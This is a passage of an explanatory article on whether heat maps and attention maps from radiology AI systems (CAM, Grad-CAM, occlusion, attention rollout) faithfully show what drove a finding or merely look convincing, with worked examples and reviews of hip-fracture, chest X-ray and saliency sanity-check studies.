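# Highlighted image regions as justification for radiology AI reports: what attention maps show and where they mislead

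## How a model produces a sentence and a highlighted region

Radiology AI models take a medical scan as input and return findings, the observations a radiologist would report, such as a fracture or fluid around the lung. Some models output a probability for each finding on a fixed list, and others write sentences. Many also return a map, a coloured overlay that scores each part of the scan, usually from blue for low to red for high. Developers present this map as the basis of the output. Some researchers regard it as a way for the reader to check the output. Others think it can look convincing without showing what drove the output, and a third group holds that a model must be built or trained to locate findings before anyone relies on the regions it marks. Much of the disagreement concerns how software computes the maps.

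*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017), a well-known early example, describes a network trained on 112,120 frontal chest X-rays. One version outputs a probability for each of 14 diseases. A published film from the paper shows a large right pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall). The network labelled the effusion correctly, and the overlay is brightest over the right lower chest. Anyone who sees "pleural effusion" next to that overlay will naturally take the bright patch as the reason for the label.

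### From an image to a grid, and from the grid to a score

Rajpurkar and colleagues shrink every X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels before passing it to CheXNet, a convolutional neural network. Each convolutional layer in such a network slides small learned filters over the previous layer's output and produces a grid with a list of numbers at each position. In later layers, the grid gets coarser and the lists get longer. The last convolutional layer outputs a small grid, often 7 by 7 or 14 by 14, with hundreds of numbers at each position. The list at each position is that region's feature vector, and each number in it measures how strongly a visual pattern learned during training is present there. The values for one pattern across the whole grid form a feature map.

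The simplest classifier adds up each feature over the grid, multiplies each total by a weight learned for the finding, and sums the results into a score. A squashing function then turns that score into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the grid had only four regions and two features, one that responds to dense white shadow and one to normal air-filled lung, and the learned weights for "effusion" were 1 and −0.5.

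| Region (patient's side) | White shadow | Air-filled lung | Contribution to "effusion" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right upper | 0 | 3 | −1.5 |
| Left upper | 1 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Right lower | 4 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Left lower | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2.5 |

The score is 6 × 1 − 7 × 0.5 = 2.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.92. Applying the weights within each region first and then adding up the regions, as in the last column, also gives 2.5.

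### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

That change of order is the whole idea behind the class activation map, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced and which Rajpurkar and colleagues used for the effusion film. Write $f_k(r)$ for the value of feature $k$ in region $r$ of the grid and $w_k^c$ for the weight of that feature for class $c$. Then

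$$M_c(r)=\sum_k w_k^c f_k(r),\qquad S_c=\sum_r M_c(r).$$

$M_c$ is the map. Its cells add up to the class score (Zhou and colleagues set a constant term to zero), so it describes the last step of the computation exactly. It doesn't show how the earlier layers computed the feature vectors. The method also works only where the pooled features feed directly into the output, so Zhou and colleagues had to remove layers from standard networks and retrain them, which in most cases lowered classification performance by 1–2%.

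Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, got rid of that restriction by using gradients. A gradient measures how fast the score would change if one number inside the network changed slightly. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the score $y^c$ with respect to every value in feature map $A^k$, averages over the $Z$ grid positions, and uses the average as the weight:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

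ReLU replaces negative values with zero. In the four-region example, a small increase in white shadow raises the score by the same amount in every region, so its averaged gradient is 1, while the other feature's is −0.5. These are the original weights, and Selvaraju and colleagues show that Grad-CAM always reduces to the class activation map for networks of this shape. In networks with more layers after the grid, the gradient can differ between regions, and averaging discards those differences. Advocates of built-in localisation stress this flaw.

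Selvaraju and colleagues use the ReLU to keep only features that raise the score of the chosen class. Without it, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired object. The output $y^c$ can be any quantity with a gradient, including a single word of a caption, so the method also works on models that generate text. In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) applied it to chest X-rays of a patient with pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) on both sides. Their model gave probabilities of 0.936 on the front view and 0.939 on the side view, and the overlays highlighted the effusions in both.

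Grad-CAM is the best-known gradient map, but there are others. The simplest shows the gradient at each pixel, and a variant called SmoothGrad averages such maps over noisy copies of the image. Hegazy, in *Deep Learning Interpretability*, warns against the common mistake of reading a pixel's gradient as its contribution to the score. The gradient measures the effect of a small change in the pixel, which can be large for a pixel that contributes almost nothing to the current score and modest for one that accounts for nearly all of it. Grad-CAM falls between a measure of sensitivity and a measure of contribution, because it multiplies a gradient by the amount of the feature present.

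### Occlusion

Occlusion changes the picture, whereas the methods above read numbers out of the network. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across photographs, reran the classifier at each position, and plotted the resulting probability of the correct label. For a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face. When the face was hidden but the dog's ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". For a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. A strongly active feature is therefore not necessarily the one the output depends on.

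In the worked example, hiding the right lower region sets both its features to zero, which lowers the score from 2.5 to −1.5 and the probability of an effusion from 0.92 to 0.18. Hiding the right upper region instead raises the probability to 0.98, because the normal lung there counted against an effusion.

Occlusion requires running the model again for every position of the square. Selvaraju and colleagues got a similar picture from Grad-CAM, on a photograph of a cat and a dog, with a tiny fraction of the computation. Occlusion also requires choosing what to put in place of the covered area. When Wollek, Graf and colleagues (2023) removed parts of chest X-rays in *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*, they avoided black patches because a mostly black image can lead the model to make random predictions. They instead filled the gaps with pieces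 of an image for which the model's confidence in the finding was zero.

### Soft attention, word by word

A model that writes needs some way of bringing the image into each word. An influential design, for everyday photographs, came from Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*. A convolutional network turned each photograph into a 14 by 14 grid, giving 196 regions with 512 numbers each. A second network wrote the caption one word at a time and kept a running summary $h$ of its progress. Before word $t$ it computed

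$$e_{ti}=f_{\mathrm{att}}(a_i,h_{t-1}),\qquad \alpha_{ti}=\frac{\exp(e_{ti})}{\sum_k\exp(e_{tk})},\qquad z_t=\sum_i\alpha_{ti}\,a_i .$$

Here $a_i$ is the feature vector of region $i$, and $f_{\mathrm{att}}$ is a small learned network that gives the region a score. The middle formula, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The last formula uses these weights to compute a weighted average of the feature vectors. This is called soft attention, and an attention map is a picture of the weights.

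Take the four regions in the order of the table, and let their scores just before the word "effusion" be 0.5, 0, 3 and 1. The exponentials are 1.65, 1, 20.09 and 2.72, which sum to about 25.45. Dividing by that sum gives weights of 0.06, 0.04, 0.79 and 0.11. The blend is then

$$0.06\,(0,3)+0.04\,(1,3)+0.79\,(4,0)+0.11\,(1,1)\approx(3.3,\ 0.4),$$

which is close to the right lower region's own vector, (4, 0).

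Since $h$ changes after every word, the attention weights change too. Each word in the report therefore has its own map, including "pleural," "effusion," "the" and "no." Whoever designs the display has to choose one word's map or average the maps of several words.

The attention map shows only part of what determines each word. Xu and colleagues' model predicts the next word from the image blend, the running summary and the previous word. Their soft-attention version also multiplies the blend by a number between 0 and 1, recalculated for each word, which can reduce the image's contribution to almost nothing. When that happens, the weights still sum to one and the map looks the same. Xu and colleagues also added a training penalty that pushed each region's weights to total about one over the whole caption, so some of the pattern in their maps comes from the penalty.

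### Many heads, many layers

Most current vision-language models (models that take an image and text and answer in text) are built on transformers, which use attention throughout. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut the image into square patches and turn each patch into a vector, so a 224-by-224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches yields 196 vectors. They add one extra vector, the class token, whose final state feeds the classifier. Each layer has several units called heads, which work in parallel, and each head computes a weighted blend of all the vectors for every vector. Their smallest model has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 144 sets of attention weights, and their largest has 32 layers of 16 heads, which gives 512 sets, any of which could supply a map.

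Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, explain why the last layer is a poor choice, though it seems the obvious one. By the upper layers, every vector holds a mixture of information from all over the input, so a large weight on the vector at patch 40 is no longer a weight on what patch 40 originally contained. They trained a six-layer text transformer to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, blanked out the input words one at a time to measure how much each mattered, and compared the results with the attention weights. The correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the sixth.

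Their remedy, attention rollout, follows the weights back down to the input. It averages the heads in each layer to get a matrix $\bar A^{(\ell)}$, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ because each layer adds its result to its own input, and multiplies the layers together:

$$\hat A^{(\ell)}=0.5\,\bar A^{(\ell)}+0.5\,I,\qquad R=\hat A^{(L)}\cdots\hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)}.$$

If in the second layer the class token takes 0.4 of its content from position 40, and in the first layer position 40 took 0.5 of its content from patch 12, that path carries 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from patch 12 to the class token. Rollout adds up the contributions of all such paths. On the verb task, its correlation in the top layer was 0.71. On a larger model that classifies the sentiment of sentences, rollout's correlation with gradients was only 0.13, compared with 0.09 for the raw weights, so the verb result is not necessarily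 typical.

The equal split between attention and identity is an assumption, and rollout leaves out everything a transformer does between its attention steps. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses terms such as "information flow" only for what the rollout matrices encode, not for what happens to the model's internal vectors. Rollout also ignores which output is being explained, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out. A film with both an effusion and an enlarged heart gets the same rollout map for both findings. In text generators, each position can draw only on earlier ones, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that this biases rollout towards the start of the input. When *AtMan* (2023) tried an adapted rollout on such a model, large artefacts appeared at the last two image patches.

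Several later methods reintroduce gradients. *GMAR* (2025) uses them to weight the heads instead of averaging the heads equally. Wollek and colleagues multiply each head's weights by the gradient for the chosen finding, set negative values to zero, and then multiply the layers. This makes the map specific to the finding, but it also means that a published "attention map" may be partly a gradient map.

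### From scores to colours

Each method produces a coarse grid of raw numbers, which the display software turns into a picture. The software usually sets negative values to zero (softmax weights have none) and then divides the rest by the largest value in that image. The contributions in the table, −1.5, −0.5, 4 and 0.5, become 0, 0, 1 and 0.125. This removes both the evidence against an effusion and the absolute size of the numbers, so the top region is full red whether its raw score was 4 or 0.04. The loss of absolute size is a problem for negative findings (statements that something is absent).

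Next, the software enlarges the grid to the size of the scan. Selvaraju and colleagues interpolate between neighbouring cells, while Xu and colleagues enlarge the grid 16 times and blur the result. This step, not the anatomy, produces the soft contours of a typical overlay. Each cell in a 14 by 14 grid covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, and Xu and colleagues note that the image areas feeding neighbouring cells overlap heavily. The edge of a red patch therefore cannot trace the edge of the fluid.

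The last step is to apply a colour scale, and conventions vary even within one figure. In the first figure of the Grad-CAM paper, red marks evidence for the class in the Grad-CAM panels, while blue marks it in the occlusion panels. Researchers who want a box instead of a diffuse region discard values below a cut-off and draw the box around the largest connected patch that remains. Zhou and colleagues set the cut-off at 20% of the map's maximum value, and Selvaraju and colleagues set it at 15%.

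### Faithful maps and plausible maps

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which people often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the model's output, so the bright regions of a faithful map are the ones that drove the output. A plausible explanation is one that convinces humans, which for a map means that it looks right to a radiologist.

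Either the label or the highlighted region can look wrong when the other looks right. *A generalized deep learning model for multi-disease Chest X-Ray diagnostics* (2020) describes a classifier that correctly labelled a pleural effusion while its Grad-CAM map highlighted an unexpected area. The paper attributes this to difficulty in localising the fluid. That may be right, but the network may equally have relied on something else in the X-ray, in which case the map was accurate. The map alone can't show which explanation is correct. Wollek and colleagues found maps for pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, that highlighted the chest tube doctors insert to treat it. The tube is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. A map that highlights the tube looks wrong, but it may be the most useful in the set because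 it can reveal that the model relies on a shortcut.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human approval cannot measure an explanation's faithfulness, because a person who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They treat a heat map as a claim about which parts of the input mattered, which experimenters can test by erasing those parts and rerunning the model. They also argue that an explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful. They imagine a text system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it, even though the highlights would misdescribe how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be perfectly faithful, since any explanation simplifies, so they ask for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes-or-no judgment. Researchers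 have not agreed on a measure since. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validation as an open problem, in which researchers rely on indirect tests whose results can vary across tasks and models.

An account of how a model produced an output is different from a justification for that output. The account describes the computation, and one way to test it is to alter the input. A justification is a reason to believe the output is true, which the reader checks against the film. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists justification and persuasion as one of several purposes of human explanation, separate from checking that the explainer has a correct internal model.

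Radiologists' own reports largely justify decisions they have already made. In *Producing radiologist-quality reports for interpretable artificial intelligence*, Gale, Carneiro and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that human descriptions are often after the fact and may not match how the person decided, and they built a system that also describes its decisions afterward. They froze a trained hip-fracture classifier and trained a second network, with soft attention over an 8 by 8 grid, to write a sentence about the fracture. The classifier's answer did not depend on the sentence, but the sentence can still be correct, and a doctor can check it against the X-ray.

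The bright patch over the right lower chest justifies a finding of fluid if there is fluid at that spot. It explains how the model reached that finding only if those pixels raised the score, which a radiologist cannot determine by looking at the film.

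## The case for showing a region beside the sentence

People who want a map next to the sentence mostly want it as a justification that clinicians can check against the film, as they already do with reports from human radiologists. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist on the team that built a hip-fracture system that writes a sentence about each fracture, makes this case in *Explain yourself, machine. Producing simple text descriptions for AI interpretability*. When radiologists explain an image to someone else, Oakden-Rayner writes, they say what features they see and where.

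The finding and its location each give the reader something to check. If a report lists an irregular mass or microcalcification (tiny specks of calcium) in the breast and then finds no evidence of malignancy, one of these statements must be wrong, because an irregular mass is a sign of cancer. An experienced reader will guess that the typist or the dictation software dropped a "No" before "irregular mass". Every month or two a clinician rings Oakden-Rayner about a slip of this kind. The location can also reveal a mistake, as when a report describes a fracture of the third metacarpal of the right foot, since the metacarpals are in the hand. The patient's sore foot usually makes clear which one the radiologist meant, and a clinician who has ordered films of both the hand and the foot can look at them. This doesn't take an imaging specialist, because the clinician only needs to see something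 abnormal at the place the report names.

A bare score of 0.92 for "fracture" allows neither check. Oakden-Rayner proposes that the software write what a radiologist would write, and is not very worried by the usual complaint that neural networks are black boxes, since other people are black boxes too. Doctors act on reports from radiologists they will never meet, with no other explanation to go on. The analogy is slightly flawed, because a clinician who notices the missing "No" can phone the radiologist to ask about it but has no one to ask when a classifier produced the result.

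Oakden-Rayner is less enthusiastic about maps on their own, suspecting that they are popular more for their looks than their usefulness, and asking what a map could sensibly highlight on a film with no fracture. The case is therefore for showing the map and sentence together, since the sentence states the finding and the map helps locate it.

### A map for every word

Researchers had built such pairs before the hip-fracture study. *MDNet* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2017) used 1,000 microscope images of bladder tissue from 32 patients. A pathologist described five features of the cells in each image and gave a conclusion. The network learned to write these descriptions using soft attention, which produced one map per word. Zhang and colleagues presented the maps as "justifications of the network diagnosis process".

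Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary soft attention tended to spread over most of the image. To sharpen it, they trained an extra module to predict the diagnosis. The module produces a map much like a class activation map, which the network adds to the calculation of the attention scores before each word. The sharper focus therefore comes from the diagnosis labels rather than the words of the report. A pathologist drew the regions needed to reach the conclusion on some test images, and Zhang and colleagues saw a "fairly strong correspondence" between these drawings and the module's map for the diagnosis. They judged this by eye, without measuring overlap, and did not compare the drawings with the maps for individual words.

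The full system's reports gave the right diagnosis 78.4% of the time, against 72.6% to 74.4% for captioning systems without attention. The improvement seems to have come from training the image and language parts jointly. When Zhang and colleagues kept the attention but trained the two parts separately, accuracy was 72.7% and 71.6% in two versions, no better than for the systems without attention.

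Wang, Peng and colleagues (2018), in *TieNet*, brought the approach to chest X-rays and found a neat way to deal with having dozens of word maps for one report. A separate attention mechanism gives each word $t$ a weight $g_t$ for its importance to the classification. If $a_t(x,y)$ is the attention on grid position $(x,y)$ at that word, the combined map is

$$a_{\mathrm{ws}}(x,y)=\sum_t g_t\,a_t(x,y).$$

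Suppose the right lower region gets attention of 0.79 at "effusion" and 0.25 at "the", and the two words have weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The region's combined value is 0.9 × 0.79 + 0.1 × 0.25, or about 0.74, so the map for "the" contributes very little. The network then uses the combined map to pool the image features for its classifier, so the map is part of the computation that produces the labels.

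Wang and colleagues' model classified films better than a classifier that used the image alone. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random film with the finding higher than a random film without it. The weighted average AUC rose from 0.722 to 0.748 on films from the collection they had trained on and from 0.741 to 0.798 on a collection from elsewhere.

The generated sentences were much weaker. Wang and colleagues concede that the reports read well but may describe diseases that aren't in the image. Oakden-Rayner disagrees that they read well, and points to repetition, bad grammar, a finding on the wrong side of the chest and a nodule with no location. A region shown beside the sentence should expose a wrong-side error. But Wang and colleagues highlight words in their sample reports and show the X-rays without an overlay, so a reader can't compare the sentence with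 the region.

### The hip-fracture study

Gale and colleagues concluded that real reports vary too much for a network to imitate, and that doctors don't need the variety. They had 50,363 frontal pelvic X-rays, including 4,010 hip fractures, and a classifier with an AUC of 0.994. For each fracture, a radiologist recorded how far the broken pieces had moved (displacement), whether the bone had fragmented (comminution) and whether one piece had pushed into another (impaction). The radiologist labelled all the fractures in under three hours, because a known fracture is easy to describe even though detecting one can be hard. The original dataset had taken six months to produce.

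Software then turned the labels into sentences by filling in a template with the degree of displacement, the type of break, its location along the neck of the femur, and any fragment pulled off the bone. Every film without a fracture got the same sentence, "No fracture was identified on this study". The whole vocabulary was 26 words.

The sentence generator is an LSTM, a network that produces a sequence one step at a time while keeping a running memory. Its input is the last grid of the frozen classifier, which has 412 numbers for each region. It applies soft attention to this grid for each word, much as Xu and colleagues did for captions.

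The classifier had never seen labels for displacement or comminution, so the features it had learned for detecting fractures must already have contained information about them. Oakden-Rayner finds this reassuring about what the classifier had learned. That's fair, but the classifier had been trained with location labels, so only the information about the fracture's character is surprising. A network's features can also contain information that the network doesn't use to decide between "fracture" and "no fracture". Oakden-Rayner also remarks that an ordinary classifier with several outputs could have filled in the template just as well. The sentence is a short list of labels in grammatical form, so its fluency isn't evidence for what it says.

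Gale and colleagues first scored the generated sentences with BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words match a reference text. Their model scored 78.0 when trained on simplified sentences and 25.7 when trained on the original reports. They give this result little weight because the simplified sentences use a fixed grammar and 26 words, which are easy to learn. They also excluded films without fractures, since the identical "no fracture" sentences would have inflated the score.

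A check of the content is more informative. A radiologist went through 200 randomly chosen fractures and judged both the generated sentence and the original report:

| | Appropriate location | Appropriate description of the fracture's character |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 99% | 78% |
| Generated sentences | 90% | 98% |

The original reports mostly lost points by leaving out the fracture's character, often because the reporting radiologist had only named the fracture. The generated sentences mostly got the location wrong by naming the adjacent part of the bone, for example by reporting a break in the middle of the neck when it was just below the ball of the joint. The judge was the same radiologist who had created the labels, which probably favoured sentences built from those labels. Location matters most for the argument about checking, because readers compare it with the film, and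 the software did worse on location than the ordinary reports.

### Five doctors and thirty fractures

The best support for pairing a map with a sentence comes from a study by Gale and colleagues. They showed five doctors 30 fractures, ten each with mild, moderate and severe displacement. The doctors had three to seven years of experience after graduation, and they read radiology reports but don't write them. Gale and colleagues asked them to imagine that the diagnosis came from an unknown and untrusted source, and to rate each explanation from 1 (completely unsatisfactory) to 10 (perfect). Maps alone averaged 4.4 (scores ranged from 2 to 6), sentences alone averaged 7.0 (6 to 8), and the two together averaged 8.8 (8 to 9).

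Those ranges barely touch, so even with five raters it seems safe to say that these doctors liked the combination best. But the maps were SmoothGrad maps of the classifier and didn't show the attention the LSTM used while writing. Because the map and the sentence came from different networks, we can't tell from the study whether the sentence came from the highlighted region.

All 30 cases were fractures, so the doctors had no false alarms to reject and no maps for "no fracture" to interpret. Gale and colleagues also didn't include a deliberately wrong map, such as one from another patient's film. That comparison could have separated the value of pointing to the right place from the appeal of having any picture at all.

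The scale measured satisfaction, as the study intended. Gale and colleagues argue that doctors want the kind of explanation they get from other people, whether or not it is produced after the fact. Oakden-Rayner describes the aim as finding a way to "convince humans" that the system is being sensible. That aim is reasonable if the system is sensible, but an explanation that also convinces people when the system is wrong does harm, and only studies that count readers' errors can detect that harm.

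*Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022), a later study by the same group, compared the fracture classifier with five radiologists on 200 fractured and 200 unfractured hips. The classifier's AUC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for the radiologists, and it was 0.980 on films from Stanford. But the cut-off chosen in Adelaide gave a substantially different balance of missed fractures and false alarms at Stanford, and the classifier made more errors on abnormal bones, such as those with Paget's disease. The template in the earlier study has no slot for diseased bone, so a reader could not have told from the generated sentence that the bone was abnormal.

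In this audit, a radiologist did use Grad-CAM maps while reviewing the classifier's errors for common patterns. This use differs from the one in the original argument because the auditor already knew which outputs were wrong and could compare many of them, while a clinician has one patient and doesn't know whether the output is right.

### Can people tell when the model is wrong?

Some evidence closer to the clinician's problem comes from research on everyday photographs. In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) built a model that answers a question about a photograph, or names the activity in it, and then justifies its answer with a sentence and a map. They collected human-written explanations to train it, and asked people to outline the evidence in some of the test photographs.

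Their examples make a good case for showing both the sentence and the region. When the question is whether a man is leaning forward, the model writes that he is riding a wave, which is true but unhelpful, while the map highlights his posture. When the question is whether it's cloudy, a sentence about a clear blue sky answers it, while a highlighted patch of sky doesn't settle much.

Park and colleagues also ran the test that is missing from the hip-fracture study. They showed people the photograph, the question, the correct answer and the explanation, but not the model's answer, and asked whether the model had got it right. It had in half the cases. These are the percentages of correct guesses:

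| Explanation shown | Questions about photographs | Activities in photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| Sentence from a model without the pointing step | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| Sentence and map | 70.0% | 80.5% |

This supports the view that explanations help people check outputs, and the sentence and region together beat the sentence alone on both tasks. But part of that advantage may come from better sentences, because adding the pointing step also improved the text. In a separate comparison on activities, judges rated 38.2% of the full model's sentences as at least as good as a human's, compared with 21.4% without pointing.

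The bigger obstacle to applying the result to radiology is that the participants knew the correct answer, whereas a clinician who knew it would not need the software. If the explanation describes vacuuming and the photograph shows something else, anyone can easily see that the model was probably wrong. Park and colleagues also found that the explanations stayed consistent with wrong answers. For one photograph, the model answered "vacuuming", highlighted an object that resembled a vacuum cleaner and wrote a sentence to match. Checking the sentence against the conclusion, as with the dropped "No", would not reveal this error. The reader has to recognise that the object isn't a vacuum cleaner, and the equivalent task in radiology can be difficult.

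The model computes two attention maps, and the difference between them matters. With $I$ for the image, $Q$ for the question and $\hat y$ for the model's own answer,

$$\alpha^{\mathrm{answer}}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(g(I,Q)\big),\qquad \alpha^{\mathrm{point}}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(h(I,Q,\hat y)\big),$$

where $g$ and $h$ are learned networks that score each position on a 14 by 14 grid. The model uses the map on the left to reach its answer. The map on the right, the one it presents as evidence, takes the finished answer as an input and so can't have contributed to it.

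Park and colleagues compared both maps with the regions that people had outlined, by ranking the grid positions from brightest to darkest and correlating the ranks. On the questions, the correlation was 0.22 for the map behind the answer and 0.34 for the map made afterwards. On the activities, it was 0.01 and 0.39. The map made afterwards looked more like human evidence, even though it played no part in the decision. That isn't very surprising, since the model learned to produce it while learning to write the kind of explanation people write. *Attentive Explanations* (2016), an earlier version of the work, states that the model "need not attend to the same evidence" when it makes a decision and when it justifies it.

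Someone who wants only a justification can accept all this. A problem arises when developers use a map like this to argue that a model bases its text on the right part of the image.

### Maps as evidence of better grounding

Developers of report generators still argue this way. Bose, Rajendran and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Alignment of Medical Vision-Language Models for Grounded Radiology Report Generation*, present VALOR, a training method meant to stop vision-language models from reporting findings that aren't in the X-ray. The model writes several candidate reports for each film. A separate, frozen expert model converts the film and each report into vectors and measures how similar they are. The most similar of $z$ candidates earns a reward of 1 and the least similar earns 0, with the others evenly spaced:

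$$r_i=1-\frac{\mathrm{rank}_i-1}{z-1}.$$

With four candidates, the rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Training gives about equal weight to this reward and to one for agreeing with the radiologist's report.

The visual reward slightly improved scores on every measure of text quality and clinical accuracy that Bose and colleagues used. For example, the F1 score for 14 findings, which penalises both missed and invented findings, rose from 55.8 to 57.2 on one public dataset and from 61.9 to 63.7 on another.

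Bose and colleagues print attention maps for example films to show that the model had also learned where to look. The original model's attention misses the lung region. After training without the visual reward, much of it falls on the left lung and the bottom of the film. With the reward, it concentrates on the right lung, where the disease is. They read this as "better visual localization", but they don't score the maps against regions marked by radiologists, so the claim about location rests on a few pictures. The reward doesn't measure location either. It compares a whole report with a whole film, so a model could earn it by naming the right disease for any reason. The improvement in the reports may be real, but the maps don't establish why it happened.

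Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanations more cautiously in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. They want clinicians to weigh an explanation alongside other evidence, as they would a CT scan that suggests an infection when the patient's blood tests don't. Clinicians who check the reasons behind individual outputs can also report problems that nobody foresaw when the system was approved. Cinà and colleagues answer the objection that people misread explanations by arguing that researchers misread p-values too, and that the remedy is training.

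They make an exception for images, however. If a system for health records singles out a patient's glucose level, the clinician knows what that input means and can judge whether it is a sensible reason. A pixel has no such meaning by itself. When a map highlights a kidney, the reader sees a kidney but cannot tell whether the model recognised one or responded to something else in the same spot.

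## The case that a convincing map need not show what drove the output

Critics have built a general argument from the doubt about the kidney, which applies to every bright patch on every kind of map. A radiologist finds a map convincing when it highlights the places a radiologist would look. The map may highlight those places because the model relied on them, but it may also do so because the image has a lot of detail there, or because the method for drawing the map favours such places whatever the model has learned. In either of the last two cases, the map would look just as convincing if the model had relied on something else. A convincing appearance is therefore no evidence about the model, even when the map happens to be right. Getting evidence requires changing the model, or the numbers inside it, and checking whether the map and the output change.

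### Maps of a model that has learned nothing

An edge detector is a simple program that marks every sharp change in brightness, without using a model or training data. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared its output on photographs with maps from a trained classifier and found that some were strikingly similar. On a chest X-ray, an edge detector would trace the heart border, the ribs and the diaphragm, all of which a radiologist checks.

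Adebayo and colleagues worked out why this happens in a network with a single layer. The network slides one 3 by 3 filter $w$ over the image, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest to get a score $S$. Number the nine positions in the 3 by 3 block around a pixel from 1 to 9. Let $a_n$ be 0 if the filter's response at position $n$ is negative and 1 otherwise, and let $w_n$ be the filter's weight for that position. The gradient at the pixel is then

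$$a_1w_1+a_2w_2+\dots+a_9w_9 .$$

In a flat area the nine values of $a$ are the same, so every pixel gets the same gradient, either zero or the sum of the nine weights. Whether or not the filter has learned anything, the gradient varies only at edges, where some of the neighbours are 1 and others are 0.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tests which methods produce maps that depend on what a network has learned. The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, one block at a time from the output down to the input, and redraws the map at each stage. A map that shows what the network learned should change a great deal. The second test shuffles the training labels and trains a network until it has memorised over 95% of them. The paper gives the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a network trained on them produces the same map as one trained on the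 true diagnoses, the map doesn't explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

| Method | How it draws the map | After randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gradient of the score at each pixel | Changed |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps weighted by averaged gradients | Changed |
| Guided Backprop | Gradient, discarding negative values at each layer on the way back | Stayed the same |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by Guided Backprop | Stayed the same |
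| Gradient × input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Object still visible, signs scrambled |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients summed over faded copies of the image, multiplied by the pixel's value | Object still visible, signs scrambled |

The last two rows show how easily a reader can misjudge a map by eye. Both methods multiply by the pixel's own value, so a black background stays at zero whatever the gradient is, and the outline of a bird was still recognisable after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of the network. When they ranked the pixels by signed value, the ranking lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, but a display that shows only absolute values hides this change.

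Reassuringly, Grad-CAM, which is common in radiology, passed. But on one of the similarity measures, its maps for the large model that classifies photographs clustered with those of the two methods that failed.

Later work has weakened the evidence against the methods that failed. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so even an untrained network may respond to it, and the maps from trained and untrained networks can match without any fault in the method. They built a harder task from pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, in which only one of the two determined the label. On this task, Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for the untrained one. Chest X-rays may well have the same problem, since the lungs fill most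 of the frame and sit in roughly the same place every time.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that the scoring rewards pure noise. A noise map shows nothing, but it gets an excellent score for sensitivity to the model because it has no correlation with any other map. They also argue that randomising the top of a network should leave some of a good map intact, because the upper layers cannot use a patch of grass that the lower layers never responded to. In their occlusion tests, Guided Backprop substantially outperformed the plain gradient, which does well on randomisation tests. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the result of a randomisation test can also depend on how the experimenter draws the random weights.

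So a method may fail the test because of the task or pass it because of noise. But Yona and Greenfeld still accept that a method can't explain a model if its maps don't depend on that model, and neither objection makes a map's appearance a valid way to judge it. Adebayo and colleagues had to randomize the model's weights to discover that, in their tasks, Guided Backprop's attractive maps barely depended on training.

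### Attention weights and their alternatives

A model uses its attention weights to compute its output, but researchers dispute whether that makes the weights an explanation of the output. The dispute began with models that read text, where the weights fall on words instead of image regions. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if the weights do explain the output, words with large weights should also matter by other measures, and moving the weights to different words should change the output.

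To check the first, they ranked the words in each text by attention, by gradient, and by how much leaving the word out changed the output. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. For film reviews, the average τ was about 0.35 between attention and gradients, and a little over 0.3 between attention and leaving words out. For newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, both averages were under 0.2. No dataset averaged more than 0.5.

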